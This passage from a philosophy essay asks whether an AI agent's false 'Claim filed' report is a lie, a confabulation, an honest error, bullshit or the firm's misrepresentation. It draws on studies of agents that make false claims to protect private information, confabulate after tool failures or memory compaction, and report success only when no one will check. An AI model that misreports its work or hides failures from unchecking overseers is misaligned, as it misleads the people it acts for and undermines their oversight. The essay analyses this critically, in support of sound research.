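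Other philosophers think that a liar needn't intend to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson imagines a student who cheated but tells the dean that he didn't. The student knows that the dean won't believe him, but the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson holds that people lie when they make a false statement they don't believe in a context where they guarantee its truth. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one doesn't believe.

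On both of these views, a speaker can lie without believing the statement is false, as long as she doesn't believe it is true. An agent that has no representation of whether the form went through may meet this condition, but so does a parking meter, which doesn't believe what it displays. If the absence of belief is enough, whether the agent lied depends entirely on whether it asserted or guaranteed anything, and on most accounts of assertion it is doubtful that it did.

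Deceiving someone differs from lying to her in that it requires no statement, can be done with a true statement, and, on the usual definition, has to succeed. If the agent had written "I completed the claim form at noon", that would have been true, since it had filled in every box before the website rejected the form. The manager would still have formed a false belief.

*Confabulation* was originally a clinical term. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with a memory impairment who has been married for thirty years. Asked how long he has been married, he answers "four months". Asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted. He fills the gap in his memory with something plausible, then fills the next gap to protect the first answer, without trying to deceive anyone.

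Here, an agent confabulates when it gives a false account without recognising that it is false and without intending to deceive. Bortolotti prefers definitions that require the account to be badly grounded rather than false, because someone can confabulate and be right by luck. She also says that people who confabulate regard their story as true, so in the strict sense confabulation requires belief. If agents have no beliefs, they confabulate only in a looser sense, by giving an unsupported answer when an accurate one would have been "I don't know".

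An *honest error* also involves a sincere speaker, but one with decent grounds. Bortolotti illustrates the difference with shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings. Sylvia picks the pair on the right because it looks brightest to her, and says so. She is mistaken about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto is confabulating, because he picks the same pair for its position without realising it and also says that it was the brightest.

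The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used *bullshit* for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow applied the term to ChatGPT. They call bullshit *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his purpose, as a student does when he pretends to have done the reading, and *soft* if he has no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to convey truths, or intends to produce convincing text. They reject the word "confabulation" because it suggests that the system normally tries to report facts and only sometimes fills a gap, whereas the same process produces both its true and its false sentences.

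This argument is weaker for an agent with tools. If the agent reports "filed" when the website accepts a form and "not filed" when the website refuses it, its reports depend on what happened, even if it cares about nothing. If it reports "filed" in both cases, it is fair to call the agent indifferent to the truth. So people can test whether an agent's reports are bullshit.

A *misrepresentation by the deployer* is a false representation, in the legal sense, that counts as the deployer's. The agent's beliefs don't matter, and the beliefs of people at the firm affect only the degree of fault.

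| Label | Is an assertion necessary? | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (traditional) | No, a statement is enough | That the statement is false | That the hearer believe it |
| Lie (no intent to deceive) | Yes, or a guarantee of truth | At least no belief that it is true | None to deceive |
| Confabulation | A claim offered as true | Strictly, that the claim is true | None to deceive |
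| Honest error | A claim offered as true | That it is true, on decent grounds | None to deceive |
| Soft bullshit | No | None | None |
| Hard bullshit | No | None about the subject | To mislead about what the speaker is up to |
| Deployer's misrepresentation | No, conduct can be enough | None, unless the claim is for fraud | None, unless the claim is for fraud |

Researchers who study AI systems disagree about how much of this to include in their definitions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts something as deception only if the model deliberately tries to create a belief that it considers false. The file-review test by Smyth and colleagues doesn't require judging intent, so it can't distinguish a lie from a confabulation.

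### Questions to ask about a false report

No single chain of yes-or-no questions will produce one label, because the agent's part and the firm's part need separate answers. Someone investigating the message could ask:

1. Is the sentence false, or is it true and misleading?
2. What was in the agent's context when it wrote the sentence, and did that text contradict the claim, support it or leave it open?
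3. Would the agent have written something else if the facts had been different, or if the reader had been able to check?
4. Is there evidence that the agent represented the claim as false, and that this shaped what it wrote?
5. Who received the sentence, and in whose name?
6. What had people at the deployer instructed, known or chosen not to find out?

The insurer can say whether it has a claim. The agent's context is also recorded, and engineers already use it to classify errors. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of test tasks for business software, has separate categories for an agent that claims to have taken an action its records don't show, one that claims success despite evidence of failure, and one that loses track of the current state.

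The question of what the agent would otherwise have written comes from the study of animals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it still whines when she is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't taking account of what she believes. An investigator could test the agent in a similar way, by rerunning its task after telling it that the manager will look at the insurer's website himself.

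The answers depend on why the claim was never filed and what the agent could see, and there are at least four possibilities.

### The agent could see the error

In the first variant, the insurer's website returns "Submission failed" and the agent still reports "Claim filed." The contrary evidence was in its context.

Agents may seldom answer dishonestly when they have no reason to. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool and then gave it a result it couldn't use. When the result was an explicit error, the model never answered dishonestly under a typical business instruction. However, the model is now old, and nothing in the task rewarded it for hiding the error.

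Agents behave differently when an honest answer has a downside. In an experiment reported in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents acting for four employees had to divide up work in a simulated company chat. Private messages showed that two employees, Alice and Carol, refused to work with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. The agents had instructions to keep private matters private but no instructions to lie, and another agent kept asking them for the real reason behind their preferences.

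Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task, when she had written privately that she was "substantially underprepared" for it. Another 66 made no false claim but gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

The written reasoning of those 41 agents is the closest thing to evidence that any of them lied. Twenty acknowledged that the claim was false before they made it. The other 21 had read the fact that contradicted it but never mentioned the conflict. However, 18 of the 20 then argued themselves out of their doubt, and 12 of those 18 came to treat the claim as true. Carol's agent first reasoned that calling her strong for the task would contradict her own assessment. It later concluded "it's not a lie" and told the others that the task was a real fit for her.

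This makes the traditional definition hard to apply, because a liar has to believe the statement is false when she makes it. If the firm's agent notes the error and then persuades itself that a completed form is as good as a filed one, it may no longer meet that condition. People also persuade themselves of false things, and we often blame them for it, but we don't always call them liars. Taraz and colleagues avoid the word and define deception by what an agent systematically does, treating its reasoning as supporting evidence. Their results come from one scenario, which they designed to make honesty difficult.

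In the pallet case, the best evidence of a lie would be that the agent kept acknowledging the failed submission in its reasoning until it sent the message, and that in reruns it admitted the failure whenever the manager was going to check. With that evidence, "lie" would be a reasonable description, if the agent can make statements at all. If the log shows only that the error was in the agent's context, the investigator can say little more than that the agent reported success when its own records showed a failure.

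The firm may be unable to get the better evidence. Taraz and colleagues couldn't check whether the two commercial models in their main experiment acknowledged their false claims, because the providers return only summaries of the reasoning. The customer doesn't need this evidence, since she can hold the firm to the message whether the agent lied or confabulated. It is up to the firm to raise the agent's behaviour with its supplier.

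### The website wrongly reported success

In the second variant, the website returns "Claim received, reference 4471" but a fault on the insurer's side has deleted the form. The agent's report is false but well grounded, and a careful employee would have written the same thing. If the agent has beliefs, the report is an honest error like Sylvia's. If it has none, the report accurately relays incorrect information from the website.

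The evidence is the website's original response, preferably from a log that the agent can't edit. The manager has no complaint against the agent. The firm still has to answer to the customer, though it has a good defence against any accusation of carelessness. It can also complain to the insurer, whose system confirmed that the claim had arrived.

A harder case is a tool response marked "ok" that contains nothing usable. Sethi and colleagues tested six kinds, in which the value the model needed was missing, garbled, out of date or replaced by the word "REDACTED". Each question asked for an exact fact that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance. The model could report the problem, give the value with a warning, present a value as if nothing were wrong, or refuse by falsely claiming that a policy prevented it from answering. The researchers counted the last two as dishonest.

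The model was dishonest more often when something appeared where the value should have been. It was dishonest in 45.3% of the cases with a redacted value and 23.3% of those with a garbled one, but in only 3.5% of those where the response broke off before the value.

"Dishonest" is a strong word for this, because the label rests on a comparison between the tool's response and the model's answer, which doesn't show that the model recognised the problem. If the website returned "ok" with a blank reference number and the agent reported "Claim filed, reference 4471", that would be a clear example of confabulation, because the agent filled the blank with a plausible number. If it reported only "Claim filed", it would have made a mistake that a hurried employee might also make, and the firm would be more exposed to a charge of carelessness because anyone could have seen the blank.

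### The record had dropped out

In the third variant, the website rejects the form at ten in the morning. The software then compresses the agent's memory, as happened to o3 in the AI Village. This process, called *compaction*, reduces the morning's work to a few lines, one of which reads "Insurance claim: form completed." At four that afternoon, the agent reports that it has filed the claim.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) argues that after an agent's history is compacted into a summary, the agent can't tell which entries came from its surroundings and which the summariser inferred, and treats both as facts. In 29 of the 35 failed runs the study traced, the action that caused the failure carried out a particular entry in the summary.

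Knowing that a record is second-hand doesn't seem to help much. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examined coding agents after compaction. In one setup, 31 of 35 agents either mentioned the compaction or referred to their earlier work as something reported to them, but they still didn't keep track of where each claim had come from. One relied on an event that it wrongly said was in the summary. Several noticed that something was missing but didn't use their tool for recovering it.

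This variant is the most like Henry's case, since the agent lacks the record and gives a plausible answer without recognising that it is unsupported. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) use the term *memory confabulation* for false notes that an agent writes to itself and then acts on. They link it to a failure to tell what one has observed from what one has made up. One agent, running on GPT-3.5, had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. After each failure it wrote itself a note about what had gone wrong, and all fourteen notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the system repeated the correct task every time.

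Dixit and colleagues use a rather broad test for confabulation, which counts any note that fails to mention the right object, even a vague but true one. The notes also weren't the only problem. When the researchers erased the agent's memory before each attempt, it solved only two of the sixteen tasks on which it had been repeating itself.

The summary's wording also matters. If it read "form completed", the agent changed "completed" to "filed" when it wrote the report. If it read "claim filed", the agent repeated its notes accurately, and the confabulation happened earlier, when the software wrote the summary. The same model may have written both the summary and the report, so it is usually clearer to say that the system confabulated and to identify the step where the false claim first appeared. An investigator could find that step by comparing the full log, the summary and the text that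 the agent had at four o'clock.

There is little reason to call this a lie. The manager can reasonably complain to whoever designed the compaction, and the customer can complain to the firm, whose log showed that the form had been rejected.

### The instructions demanded success

In the fourth variant, someone at the firm has written "End every job by telling the customer that it has succeeded" into the agent's instructions. The website rejects the form, and the agent writes "Claim filed."

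The agent may just be producing a required line, as a call-centre worker reads a script. Smith and colleagues point out that apparent deception by a model is sometimes better explained as role play or as following an instruction to say something false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also lists role play, jokes, fiction and error among the ways to say something false without lying.

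Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they instead gave it dramatic scenarios, such as guarding a secret facility under the White House, it almost always returned to its usual identity once told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first kind of prompt may change a model's beliefs, in which case its false statements about itself would be sincere. Similarly, the firm's instructions might say that the insurer's error messages are always false. An agent that accepted this and reported "Claim filed" would be passing on the firm's mistake.

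An investigator could remove the instruction and rerun the job, or ask the agent separately whether the insurer had accepted the form. But the more important evidence is who wrote the instruction, when and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can lie to other people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. If the manager knew that this claim had failed and told the agent to report success to the customer, he lied to her through the agent, whatever was going on inside it.

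A general instruction written months earlier is different. Its author had no belief about this particular claim, so the traditional definition of lying doesn't fit. Carson's definition comes closer, since the author can't have believed that every such message would be true, and the messages go out under the firm's name. Frankfurt's term "bullshit" probably fits best, because the author wanted customers to feel reassured and didn't care whether the reassurance was accurate.

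Instructions can also lead agents to make false claims without asking for them. In the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, 38% of agents avoided all deception when nobody had mentioned confidentiality, but only 20% did when given the standard instruction to protect private information. A firm's instruction never to admit internal failures to customers could have a similar effect.

Telling the agent to be honest may not fix this. Taraz and colleagues added the sentence "Never lie" on the employee's behalf to the instructions of five models. The number of agents that made false claims barely changed, from 30 in 100 to 28, but the number that acknowledged the falsehood in their reasoning beforehand fell from 21 to 12. The samples were small. If the effect is real, the instruction made the agents' reasoning look more innocent without making their messages more accurate, and an investigator who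 relied on the reasoning would find fewer lies.

In this variant the firm answers to the customer and can't blame the agent for following its instructions. Inside the firm, whoever wrote the instruction answers to anyone it misled. A manager who wrote it himself and then believed the result has no complaint against anyone else.

### One message, two readers

The labels exclude each other only when they apply to the same speaker. An agent can't both lie and confabulate in making one claim, because a liar doesn't believe the claim, while a confabulator believes it or at least doesn't recognise that it is false. But the firm is a separate party, so if compaction removed the record of the rejected form, the message to the customer is both a confabulation by the agent and a misrepresentation by the firm. If the manager then learns the truth and tells the customer that all is well, his statement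 is a lie.

So a firm that says "our agent didn't lie, it confabulated" may be right, but that doesn't answer the customer, who was asking whether the firm had told her something false. The firm's responsibility also doesn't show that the agent lied, just as an accident doesn't show that the driver meant to crash.

Under the proxy account, the message can count as the firm's statement to the customer but not to the manager, who also received it, because he acts for the firm. If it did count as the firm's statement to him, and he replied "What's the claim number?", the firm would owe him an answer that he would have to find himself.

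Whether agents can make assertions matters more for him than for the customer, because the customer can turn to the firm and he can't. If agents can make assertions, calling the agent's message a lie or a confabulation describes the whole wrong done to him. If they can't, his only complaint is about a product.

When the deployer and the principal are different parties, the deployer can also be held responsible for what the agent tells the principal. If a bank's agent tells a customer that it has disputed a card payment for her, the report can't be her own assertion, but it can be the bank's representation to her. The proxy account fails for internal reports in the pallet case because the firm is both deployer and principal, not merely because the reader is the principal.

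Agents can also be more candid with the person they act for than with outsiders. In one run of Taraz and colleagues' experiment, Alice's agent noticed that it had just posted a false claim, considered correcting it, and left it up because it was useful. It admitted this only to Alice. In another run, Carol's agent posted nothing about her reasons and told her that it wouldn't disclose the real reason or invent a false one.

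An agent that misleads outsiders but is honest with its principal, Alice, gives her a chance to correct the false statement. If she does nothing, her silence may endorse it, as a principal's silence can endorse a spokesperson's remark. If the agent instead told the customer truthfully that the claim had failed but told the manager that it had gone through, the firm would have misrepresented nothing to the customer, and she would have no complaint. Only the manager would be misled, at least until he passed the report on.

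### No liar, but someone to answer

A fictionalist can accept almost all of this. On that view, the agent's "I" is an imaginary speaker, who can lie only within the fiction, as Iago lies to Othello. So the agent didn't actually lie when it wrote "Claim filed", nor did it confabulate in the strict sense, because nobody sincerely believed the statement. The firm is still answerable because its actions in deploying the agent were real.

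One advantage of this position is that it allows for a human liar, such as a manager who orders a false report. It also easily handles the website that wrongly reported success and the record that dropped out, two cases where it was never plausible to accuse the agent of lying.

The objection to fictionalism is that it ignores the difference between an agent that hides a failure and one that misses it. The fictionalist says that in both cases no one lied and the firm is responsible. But the manager would want to know which kind of agent he has. He can give an agent that loses records a better memory or check its work against the log, but an agent that hides failures may also mislead whoever does the checking. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument for giving strategic deception separate attention. A developer can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, but a model that deceives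 strategically and can detect when people are testing it might undermine the measurement.

The fictionalist can reply that this is a difference between two faults of design or training. There is good evidence that some false reports are such faults. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard instructions in nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added one sentence that made the model declare its retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Dixit and colleagues got a similar improvement by having a program extract the failures from the log instead of asking the agent what had gone wrong. The share of notes that mentioned the right object rose from 0% to 86%.

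Neither remedy required anyone to decide whether the model was lying. The first also suggests that the model could often recognise a failure but didn't report it unless the format included a place to do so. That seems more like bad design than concealment.

The reply is harder to defend when the agent's report depends on whether the reader will check it. Suppose reruns show that the agent admits a failed submission whenever the manager is going to check the insurer's website, and reports success whenever he isn't. The fictionalist can call this a training fault too, and perhaps it is, since rewarding apparent success might produce it. But to describe the fault, she has to say that the agent's reports vary with what the manager is likely to find out and leave him with a false belief when he can't find out, which is most of what people mean by hiding something.

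The fictionalist can still deny that the agent lied if she accepts that the real system is at fault, and not just the character. Mallory's theory permits this, since props are real objects. The manager then has a reason to treat the two agents differently that doesn't depend on anyone's game of make-believe. But the fictionalist can no longer suggest that calling the speaker imaginary settles how much of the deception is imaginary.

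She and her opponent would still disagree about blame. If the agent lied, it might deserve resentment as well as repair, but resentment seems hard to justify toward a system that probably has nothing to lose. If the fault lies in design or training, the people to blame are those who built the agent, rewarded it for looking successful or kept using it after they knew. The second description is more useful to the manager because it identifies whom to call, but it shouldn't be used to play down what the agent did. An agent that reports success only when nobody will check needs closer supervision than one that forgets, and a firm that knowingly keeps such an agent running can't tell its next customer that the message was a glitch.
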